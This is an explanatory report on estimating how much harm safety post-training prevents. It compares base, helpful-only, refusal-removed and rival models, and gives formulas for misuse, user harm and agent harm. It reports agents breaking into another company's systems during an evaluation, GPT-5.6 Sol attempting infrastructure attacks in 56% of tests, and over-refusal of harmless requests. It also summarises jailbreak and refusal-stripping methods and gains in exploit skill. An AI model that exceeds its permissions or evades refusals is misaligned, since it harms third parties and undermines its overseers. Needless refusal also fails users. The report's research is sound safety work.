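# Estimating the Harms That Post-Training Actually Prevents

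## Post-training and the missing untreated model

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It turns a program that continues documents into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. One part, safety training, is meant to reduce harmful answers and actions. For instance, the model learns to decline a request for help with a weapon and to respond with care to a user who mentions suicide.

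Developers rarely release a version of a model without its safety training, so nobody sees how much harm that version would have done. To estimate the harm prevented, researchers have to substitute another model and make assumptions about what people do after a refusal.

### From text prediction to a released assistant

Engineers first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In pre-training, the model adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to better predict each next piece of this text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) follows general usage in calling the result a base model. A base model has learned a great deal but has no settled habit of answering questions. It may answer one, or it may continue with more questions, as a web page might.

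Post-training commonly combines three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. Preference training, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

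The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, reports that it uses 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 answer pairs for DPO. Safety is one category of data alongside chat, mathematics and instruction following. CoCoNot, a safety dataset of requests that an assistant should not simply fulfil, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples, compared with 302,406 from the chat collection WildChat. The reinforcement-learning prompts cover instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, but have no safety category. Other developers order the stages differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5, another open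 model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a separate alignment stage.

Harmful behaviour can change even when post-training includes no safety data. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested published snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. For the conversational version, the rate was 3.0% after SFT, rose after DPO, and fell only to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers also trained some variants by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, none of them on a safety set. The variant trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, and the one trained on general prompts 55.7%. Some of the fall to 10.3% may be due to incompetence,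 since the judging model marked an answer unsafe only if it gave substantive help. Even so, post-training without safety data can evidently raise or lower the rate of harmful answers considerably, so a comparison that attributes the whole effect of post-training to safety training will be wrong by an unknown amount.

### Safety training and external safeguards

Safety training covers more than refusal. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on both benign and harmful queries, which teaches the model which requests to refuse as well as how to refuse them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer safe requests completely, to give only the permissible content when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, and to refuse and suggest something safer when it can't provide any of what was requested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes age-specific training,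 including training against romantic roleplay with users who are probably under 18.

A released product also has protections outside the model's weights. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), post-training included demonstrations of correct refusals, which are a form of safety training. In the company's API, xAI also puts a fixed reminder of the safety policy at the start of each conversation and filters what users send. The reminder and the filters are external safeguards, because xAI could remove either without retraining the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists others, including identity checks, classifiers applied to the model's output, account bans and reports to law enforcement.

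External safeguards and safety training overlap slightly, because what the safeguards catch can become training data for the model. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer collects new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), partly from its classifiers' logs, and adds them to the training data of both the classifiers and the assistant every 24 hours.

Still, the distinction determines which protection remains when a developer publishes the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable filters outside an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. The effects of safety training are in the weights themselves, although users can undo them with further training. On a hosted service both kinds of protection operate at once, so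 a low count of harmful answers does not show which one kept it low.

### The comparison that nobody observes

The harm that safety training prevents is the harm that would occur without it minus the harm that occurs with it. Researchers can observe only the second quantity, and only imperfectly. A vaccine trial measures infections with and without the vaccine by leaving one group unvaccinated, but a safety-trained model is released to all its users at once, which leaves no untreated group for comparison.

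Even a trial could not establish that a particular refused user would have gone on to hurt someone. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a paper on causal inference about treatments, explains that a trial identifies the outcomes in each group but not the pair of outcomes that one person would have had under both treatments. A trial could therefore estimate only the difference between a population's total harm with post-training and its total harm without it.

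The phrase "without it" must also be defined. A developer that skipped safety training would probably tighten its filters, restrict who could sign up, or keep the model in-house. The cleanest comparison changes only the safety training and keeps the model's capabilities, filters, sign-up rules and release the same, with rival models still on the market. This scenario is somewhat artificial, but an estimate that let everything vary at once would measure company strategy more than training.

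Clymer and colleagues distinguish three situations: no assistant, a "pre-mitigation" assistant that answers every request, and a "post-mitigation" assistant with its safeguards on. Their main result is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, which developers can use to judge whether a release is acceptable. The harm that safeguards prevent is the risk with the unsafeguarded assistant minus the risk with the safeguarded one. A very capable model can do badly on the first measure and very well on the second, because it adds risk but would have added far more without its safeguards. Their safeguarded assistant combines refusal training with classifiers and bans, so the second measure captures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of safety training, both assistants would need the same external safeguards.

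### Stand-ins for the untreated model

The untreated model in a study is whichever model the researchers use to represent the same system without safety training. Five candidates are available.

| Stand-in | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model after text prediction and before any post-training | What did post-training as a whole change? |
| Helpful-only model | A model that its developer post-trained to be capable and obliging, but not to refuse harmful requests | What did safety training change in an otherwise similar assistant? |
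| Refusal-removed model | A released model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses | What can a person obtain by stripping the refusals out? |
| Another developer's less restricted model | A rival product or download with looser rules | What can refused users get elsewhere? |
| The product before a change | An earlier version of the same service | What did one update do, for the people who use the product? |

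The base model is the easiest to obtain, since many open-weight developers publish theirs, but it differs from the assistant in almost every way. It follows instructions poorly, which may explain a low rate of useful harmful answers. It is also no longer fully untreated. OpenAI ran safety classifiers over the training data for GPT-5.6, and it attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to the composition of that model's pre-training data. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety material before post-training and tests whether the effect survives fine-tuning on 9,000 records with no safety content. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) intervenes even earlier, and finds that starting early makes the model less prone to over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. As developers adopt such methods, a comparison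 with the base model will miss a growing share of their safety work.

A helpful-only model comes closest to the missing untreated model. Its abilities stay near those of the released version. When OpenAI tested biological skill by having both models predict how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only model scored 0.45 and the main one 0.42. The problem is how developers make these models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o. OpenAI filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model with a reward for answering every query. The second step actively trains compliance, so it may produce a model more willing to help with harm than one trained neither to comply nor to refuse. The opposite error also occurs. OpenAI trained a helpful-only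 version of its reasoning model o3-mini without safety data, and it still refused in some domains. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* uses the same label for snapshots with the harmlessness training removed. "Helpful-only" therefore describes an aim more than a procedure, and two laboratories' figures under that name may not be comparable. Outsiders also seldom get access to these models.

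Anyone with the skill can remove refusals from an open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. This comparison has a practical meaning that the others lack, because people can download and use the altered model. It bears on the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a released model and the same model with its safeguards removed. But the alteration can damage the model's abilities or leave some refusals in place, and either fault makes the untreated model look safer than it would have been.

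Another developer's model differs in training data, abilities, price and users. Two branches of Olmo 3 share a base model and a developer, but Latif and colleagues decline to attribute the gap between them to reasoning training, because the branches also differ in data and objectives. The case for attributing a gap to one kind of training is even weaker when the models come from different companies. Testing a rival model can show what help is already available to someone the first model refuses.

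Comparing a product before and after an update provides data from real users of both versions, which no laboratory comparison can do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators identified excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. The app and its users stayed much the same while the model's behavior changed twice. However, both versions had been through safety training, so such a comparison can show the effect of changing the amount of safety training but not of omitting it. Successive models are harder to compare than successive updates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra is also much better at hacking, so each refusal withholds more capable help.

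### A formula for misuse

Where a person sets out to do harm and asks a model for help, the quantity of interest breaks into parts:

H = N × (c0 − c1) × a × (1 − s) × p

- H is the number of harmful events that safety training prevents over some period.
- N is the number of harmful requests that users make in that period.
- c0 and c1 are the compliance rates, the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing. c0 is the rate without safety training and c1 the rate with it.
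- a is the share of those answers that are accurate and complete enough to be of use.
- s is the share of refused users who find equivalent help, from another model, a search engine or a book. This is substitution.
- p is the chance that an accurate answer, in the hands of someone who could not have replaced it, leads to harm.

Multiplying N by the difference in compliance gives the number of requests that only the untreated model would have answered. The remaining terms remove the wrong answers, then the users who would have found what they needed anyway, then those who never acted on it. Because the terms multiply, a tiny value for any of them makes the product tiny. A safety-trained model that refuses almost everything prevents little if the answers it withholds would have been useless or can be found by searching. Laboratory tests mostly measure c0 and c1, which are the easiest terms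 to measure, and provide very little information about s or p.

Published risk models have a similar structure. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits attempts into the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor, and finds across nine attack scenarios that AI raises risk through all four factors, with none of them dominant. When events differ greatly in size, H in the formula above would need to be multiplied by the average damage per event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first sets a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI and then has experts estimate how much AI adds, while the formula compares two worlds that both contain the model. This difference raises the question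 of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the terms are unrelated, and they probably are not. People with serious intentions are likely to try harder, so refusals may be least effective against the users with the highest p. Calculating the product separately for each kind of request and user, then adding up the results, addresses this problem. Using a single value of a also assumes that an answer extracted from the safety-trained model is as good as one the untreated model gives freely. Clymer and colleagues instead grade each answer on a scale from useless to as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's.

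Their model also accounts for time, which the formula leaves out. In it, users who break through the safeguards have the same chance of success as they would without them, but they must first spend extra hours on evasion, and some users don't have enough time for the whole attempt. A refusal that a patient person can defeat may therefore still prevent harm. A measure of compliance after unlimited retries would miss this effect.

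The number of requests, N, may also depend on whether the model has had safety training. If users expect to be refused, some never ask, so the requests recorded on a deployed service undercount those an untreated model would have received. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, which rules out this deterrence. Allowing for it means replacing N × (c0 − c1) with N0 × c0 − N1 × c1, where N0 and N1 are the numbers of requests without and with safety training. Retries have the opposite effect and inflate the recorded count, since one refused person who rephrases a question six times appears in the logs as seven requests. Some of the people whom refusals deter go straight to another tool, so they should be counted in s as well as in N.

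External safeguards complicate c0 and c1. OpenAI runs its published safety tests on the model without system-level protections, which is the right way to examine the model itself. On a hosted service, though, a classifier would have blocked some of the requests that the model refused, so those refusals prevented no additional harm. The formula should therefore use the compliance rates of the whole service, with the filters running for both the treated and untreated models. For an open-weight model, the model's own rates are the better choice because users can switch the filters off.

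### Harm to the user, and harm by an agent

Misuse is one of three families of harm, and the formula fits the other two badly. In the second, the model harms the user by encouraging a delusion, a starvation diet or a plan for suicide. The user may not have requested anything harmful. In the situations OpenAI tries to imitate in its tests, the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. There is no harmful request to count, so there is no compliance rate. The accuracy of the model's answers also may not matter, because the damage can come from warmth, flattery or agreement.

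A more suitable expression is H = V × (h0 − h1), where V is the number of vulnerable people who use the assistant over a period, and h0 and h1 are the chances that such a person comes to harm without and with safety training. The expression doesn't need a separate term for substitution, because both chances already include the effects of whatever else the person would have done, such as calling a friend or sitting alone. This also makes them hard to estimate, since the developer sees little of these people's lives. Wang and colleagues found that the helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, which is a reason to think h0 exceeds h1. But the difference can be negative, because a curt refusal may leave a person in distress worse off than a clumsy attempt to help.

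The third family belongs to agents, models that have tools such as a browser or a command line and carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can do damage that nobody asked for. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank, draws the contrast between a model that obediently helps a malicious user and one that disobeys rules in an attempt to be helpful. OpenAI likewise plans separately for malicious users and for unauthorized actions by the model itself. For the latter, N becomes the number of tasks that people hand to agents, and nearly all of those tasks are innocent. The expression becomes

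H = T × (u0 − u1) × (1 − d) × q

with T for the tasks, u0 and u1 for the rates of harmful unauthorized action per task without and with safety training, d for the share of such actions that monitors or people stop in time, and q for the chance that an action nobody stopped does real damage. Substitution disappears, because no frustrated user is left to look elsewhere. T may well depend on safety training, but in the opposite direction from N: customers would give fewer tasks and narrower permissions to an agent they did not trust.

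OpenAI's tests illustrate how u can vary. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks in that evaluation into tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Because OpenAI chose tasks that invite cheating, these figures don't measure how often the models would do this in ordinary work. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the original break-in, but that is a claim about d, not u.

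The choice of stand-in matters even more when estimating harm from agents than harm from misuse. A base model can hardly run a long task, so comparing against one would make post-training appear to create the harm from agents. In a sense it does, because post-training includes both the training that makes a model able to act and the safety training that restrains it. Isolating the effect of the safety training requires a stand-in that has been trained to act but has not had the safety training.

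## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

The most direct way to estimate what post-training changes is to give a base model and its tuned version the same harmful prompts, grade both sets of answers, and subtract the tuned model's compliance rate from the base model's. The difference estimates c0 − c1, the fall in compliance in the misuse formula, with the base model as the untreated model.

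Early comparisons measured toxic language. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback, OpenAI gave both models the openings of sentences and scored how toxic the continuations were. The tuned model wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Meta ran a similar comparison for Llama 2 in 2023 and reported almost no toxic output from the chat versions. These tests were reasonably fair to both kinds of model because base models already continue text. Newer tests use requests for help with something harmful, which only the tuned model has learned to recognise as requests.

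### How far compliance falls

Latif and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 models on a second set of prompts, AILuminate, as well as SORRY-Bench. The rate of unsafe answers fell less on AILuminate than on SORRY-Bench, from 35.4% for the base model to 9.8% for the conversational version. The version trained to reason at length before answering gave unsafe answers more often than the conversational version on both sets. For each set, a Claude model labelled one answer per prompt as safe or unsafe.

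Messenger (2026) reports both larger and smaller effects in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*. The paper presents a tool that scans a model's internal activity for signs that someone has altered its safety training. Messenger measured the compliance of 14 models to check the tool against their behaviour. Only two of the 14 are base models, both from Meta's Llama family, so the study contains two base-and-tuned pairs.

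| Model | Prompts and grading | Base | Tuned | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | JailbreakBench, refusal phrases (Messenger) | 88% | 30% | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench, refusal phrases (Messenger) | 75% | 57% | 18 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | SORRY-Bench, Claude as judge (Latif and colleagues) | 39.0% | 3.9% | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | SORRY-Bench, Claude as judge (Latif and colleagues) | 39.0% | 7.6% | 31.4 |
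| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | AILuminate, Claude as judge (Latif and colleagues) | 35.4% | 9.8% | 25.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | AILuminate, Claude as judge (Latif and colleagues) | 35.4% | 15.3% | 20.1 |

Messenger's small test gave each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The requests covered nine categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The model wrote one answer to each, at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), always choosing the most likely next token. A program then searched the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases and sorted the answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Every published rate is a multiple of one fortieth, allowing for rounding, so partial compliance evidently counts as half.

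There were so few prompts that the fall for Llama 3.1 8B amounts to three and a half requests. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from roughly −11 to 46 points, which includes zero. For Llama 3.2 3B it runs from about 33 to 82 points, so post-training clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

Chance may explain some of the gap between the two pairs, but the tuned models in the study differ too much for chance to explain everything. Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with 5% of the requests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B with 38%, and Mistral 7B (version 0.3) with 95%. Messenger did not test Mistral's base model, but because compliance can't exceed 100%, post-training can have lowered Mistral's compliance on this test by at most 5 percentage points. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. The tuned Llama models with 1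 billion and 8 billion parameters both complied with 57% of requests, while the 3-billion-parameter model complied with 30%.

The tuned Mistral also appeared permissive under a different grader. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for suppressing neurons associated with aggressive text while a model writes, and reports how much this reduces the share of answers marked unsafe by Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. In English, the share fell by 40.1 percentage points for the tuned Mistral, so at least 40.1% of its answers must have been marked unsafe before suppression. By the same reasoning, the minimum is 56.1% for Mistral's base model and 50.7% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. These minimums do not show how much the unsafe share fell from base to tuned, but they make it unlikely that Messenger's phrase search alone produced Mistral's high score.

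The most likely reason for this variation is that post-training differs between developers. Their training data may include anywhere from almost no refusals to thousands, and few developers describe their safety data as fully as the Allen Institute does. The form of the examples also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that explicit refusal statements in the training answers teach a model to react to superficial cues, so it may decline to answer a question about where to shoot a good photo. Training on only the reasons for refusing reduced these false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. An average effect over many pairs would therefore depend mostly on which developers were in the sample.

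### The prompt changes the base model's score

Because a base model continues text, it may not answer a harmful question typed on its own. Researchers usually add something to the prompt to make an answer more likely, such as "Question" and "Answer" labels, a few example exchanges, or the tuned version's chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Messenger used a chat template whenever a model's software supplied one. Base models' software often does not, so a base model and its tuned version may have received differently formatted prompts.

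The choice of how a base model's answers begin can change its rate of harmful answers more than post-training does. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first few tokens of an answer and let the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model write the rest. They used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the unsafe requests with one opening and 42.4% with another that was almost identical. This difference of 42 percentage points, with no change to the model's weights, is larger than the 35-point fall that Latif and colleagues measured between the same base model and its finished conversational version. The two studies used different prompts and graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a researcher could evidently make post-training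 appear to have a very large effect on Olmo 3, or none, by choosing a different opening for the base model's answers.

Tuned models are also sensitive to settings, though the available figures suggest they are less so. Latif and colleagues switched the "thinking" mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at all four model sizes they tested. The largest rise, from 31.7% to 40.8%, was in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

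A base model varies more partly because post-training largely settles how an answer starts. Wang, Dravid and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model, token by token, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two disagreed most over the first two tokens and made similar predictions after that, given the same preceding text. They cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that safety training can also concentrate its changes in the first few tokens. If so, much of what the subtraction measures is a change in the odds of a few opening words. Those odds matter in practice because most users take whatever opening the model produces, though a user who runs the model on a private computer can supply the opening instead.

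Researchers must therefore choose what c0 measures. For a casual user, the relevant figure is the base model's rate with an ordinary prompt, but for someone determined to misuse the model, it is the higher rate with the best prompt that person could find. A careful comparison would report scores for both the base and tuned models under several prompt formats, because a score from one format depends on the researcher's skill at prompting as well as the model's tendencies.

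### Base models that refuse

Wang, Dravid and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that base models can refuse requests without any safety training. Their own experiments suggest that the models learn this from pre-training data, which now includes conversations with AI assistants and synthetic imitations that developers add. A base model trained on many refusals can continue a harmful request with one.

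The evidence for this account is stronger for reasoning than for refusal. In the late stage of Olmo 3's base training, the word "okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the base model reasons when researchers start its answer with a suitable form of the word. To check that the training text caused this, Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token training mix and repeated that stage of training. When its answers began with "chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems, against 2.4% for the model trained without the edit. They ran no such experiment for refusals, but they found that when an answer opens with an apology, the model's internal state comes to resemble its state while reading refusals in the training data. The apology also made the model refuse safe requests, such as a question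 about stopping a Python program. These results are consistent with the model copying a familiar kind of text, but they do not prove where the behavior came from.

The base model has already learned some refusal behavior from other companies' assistants, because their refusals appear in its training text. Comparing it with the tuned model is therefore like running a vaccine trial in which some of the unvaccinated group got the vaccine elsewhere. Subtracting the base model's score from the tuned model's gives the effect of this developer's post-training, given that those refusals already exist. That effect is a valid quantity to estimate, but it is smaller than the effect of safety training as a general practice.

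Some developers now deliberately include safety training in pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added regular passages of safety reflection to the pre-training text and tested the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks from the JB-Completions set succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions trained with the reflections. Post-training the last of these models could lower its attack success rate on that test by at most about one percentage point.

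### Inability that looks like safety

A model that cannot give useful help may score as safe. For example, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, and had Gemini judge the replies. The model refused every prompt, but Gemini rated 96.2% of the refusals as low in quality and only 0.4% as high. The researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the Hausa text at all. It also scored only 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness on 200 harmless prompts.

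Lemofouet and colleagues call this the base model because they started from it, but Alibaba had already post-trained it. Their experiment therefore compares an existing assistant with versions that had further safety training in Hausa. The starting model and all four of those versions refused 100% of the harmful prompts, so subtracting one rate from the other gives an effect of zero. The training did change the model's behavior a good deal, but the refusal rate on harmful prompts couldn't rise because it was already 100%. In the best version, Gemini rated 45% of the refusals as medium or high in quality, and the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 9.6% to 24.5%.

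The perfect score is also weak evidence about how safe Hausa speakers are with other models. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which an open-weight model gave unsafe answers to Hausa prompts. They also cite earlier work in which translating harmful requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's refusals. A model with the same safety training but better Hausa could easily score worse on this test and be more dangerous.

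Different graders can score an incoherent reply in opposite ways. Gemini had to label each Hausa reply safe or unsafe, and an incoherent reply is safe. Messenger's program searched for refusal phrases and would count an incoherent reply as compliance because it contains none. The same incoherent base model could therefore score close to 0% with one method and close to 100% with the other. This may contribute to the high figures for the Llama base models, whose continuations did not have to be helpful to count. Latif and colleagues, who ran two more graders on some of their tests, warn that absolute rates from different graders are not interchangeable.

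Even a classifier that reads the content can fail to distinguish text that is merely harmful from text that would help someone cause harm. In tests by Basu and colleagues, Mistral's base model solved only 10.2% of grade-school mathematics problems and scored close to chance on a multilingual reading test. Llama Guard still marked at least 56.1% of its English answers unsafe. Some of those answers may well have been dangerous, but a model this weak at following a task is unlikely to have given working instructions more than half the time.

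Two additions to the design would catch most of these errors. The first is a set of harmless requests matched to the harmful ones in difficulty. A model that fails at the harmless requests lacks the ability, however it responds to the harmful ones. The second is a grade for how useful each answer would be. In the misuse formula, this means measuring a, the share of useful answers, separately for each model, because a base model and its tuned version differ too much in ability to use the same value for both.

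### Dangerous ability that post-training adds

The errors above concern how researchers measure a base model. A deeper difficulty is that post-training makes a model more capable, and some of the added capability is dangerous. Better measurement would only make this difficulty more visible.

The Chinese developer Z.ai provided an unusually clean example in August 2026. In its launch announcement for GLM-5.3, Z.ai wrote that "Scaling post-training is all we did" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), confirms that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributes every gain to post-training. Those gains include skills in attacking software.

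| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Write an input that triggers a known bug | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn bugs in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploit flaws in applications, V8 and the Linux kernel (869 tasks) | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same, with more time | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

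The improvement was modest at triggering bugs, where GLM-5.2 was already strong, and much greater at exploiting them, which is closer to what an attacker needs. ExploitBench awards credit for each step from crashing the program to controlling it. According to noze, models sometimes complete these steps using a different bug from the one the task intended. That makes the score a poor measure of skill with a particular flaw, though it would matter little to an attacker which bug worked.

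DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and that the model's skill at exploiting them then grew more than the company had intended. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation.

GLM-5.2 was already post-trained, so this compares two amounts of post-training on one base, not a base model with its tuned version. That is an advantage here because both models can follow instructions and use tools, so the gain can't come merely from one of them having learned to take a test. The model card lists ability scores but no refusal rates, so it shows what the extra training added to the model's ability to do harm, but not how much of that ability a misuser could use.

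The effect of post-training as a whole can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect of its safety part. Let B be the harm the base model would do, K the harm from a model that has had all the training in abilities but no safety training, and R the harm from the released model. Then

B − R = (K − R) − (K − B)

A base-versus-tuned comparison tries to estimate the left side. K − R is the harm that safety training prevents, and K − B is the harm that the training in abilities adds. Suppose that B is 10, K is 100 and R is 40. Safety training then prevents 60 units of harm, while post-training as a whole increases harm by 30. Someone who looked only at the base and released models would conclude that safety training had failed, even though it had prevented more than half of the harm.

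The chance that a harmful request gets a useful answer is c × a, so post-training lowers it only if compliance falls by a larger factor than usefulness rises. In Messenger's figures, compliance fell by a factor of 2.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Basu and colleagues tested the same 8B pair on ordinary tasks and found that the tuned version scored 6.3 times as high as the base model on grade-school mathematics (80.4% against 12.7%), but only 1.2 times as high on finding answers in a passage. If a dangerous task resembles the mathematics, with many steps that must all be right, post-training may have made the 8B model more useful to a misuser despite the added refusals. If the task is closer to looking something up, the refusals roughly offset the gain. Both compliance rates rest on 20 prompts, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic more than they show anything about Llama.

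The base model already has some of the ability that post-training appears to add. The Olmo 3 base model solved 42% of a standard set of mathematics problems when it began its own answers and 78% when Wang, Dravid and colleagues supplied the first two tokens. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 75%. For a user who knows such tricks, B is therefore higher than an ordinary test suggests, and K − B is smaller. The researchers found no opening that worked for Llama 3.1 8B, so the method doesn't always work. It also seems unlikely to enable a base model to complete an attack on V8, which could take up to 300 rounds of commands and results in Z.ai's tests, although Z.ai has not published the base model's score.

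The sign of B − R will also differ between kinds of harm. A base model can already produce insults and slurs, so K − B is small for toxic language, and the drop from the base model to the tuned one is a fair estimate of what training prevented. But models gain most of their ability to hack, or to do damage as agents working over many steps, during post-training, so a helpful-only model is a better comparison for those harms.

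## Comparing models trained with and without safety training

A developer can isolate the effect of safety training by training two versions of the same starting model, changing only the safety data or the reward for safe behaviour. Both versions share the same pre-training and the same practice at following instructions and using tools. The difference in harm between them is K − R, the harm that safety training prevents. Practice at following instructions and using tools raises the harm from both versions, so its effect cancels out in the subtraction.

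Leaving safety examples out of a training run means either training for less time or replacing them with other data, and either choice can change the model's abilities. Two runs of the same recipe also differ by chance, so a careful experimenter trains each version more than once.

Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for a frontier model. They would need the model from before safety training, the rest of the post-training data and a great deal of computing power, and developers of closed models publish neither the earlier model nor the data. Even small open models take a lot of computing power to study this way. For *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) needed roughly 400 days of processor time to train and test variants of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and lacked the memory to retrain all of a model's weights.

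European rules may widen access somewhat. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test their models, and adequate access can include the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators could then test a helpful-only model, but they would still depend on how the developer made it.

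### Two kinds of safety training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment of this kind from OpenAI, although both models had safety training. It compares OpenAI's older method, which taught a model to judge the request and then comply or refuse, with a newer method that judges the answer.

The older method made a model sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked neutrally how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. A test of only blunt requests would therefore have overstated how well o3 withheld this information.

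The newer method is how GPT-5 learned to give only the permissible part of an answer, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning scores each answer with

r = h × s

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Because the two terms multiply, a dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is. The model can also earn a high h indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative.

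For the controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two models with a recipe similar to o4-mini's. They had the same architecture, pre-training data, amount of safety training and other post-training data, and differed only in the method of safety training. Yuan and colleagues gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers per prompt from each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, with "dual-use" prompts being those that look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. It also marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

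| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The last column compares two released products, one using the newer method and the other using the older one. They also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

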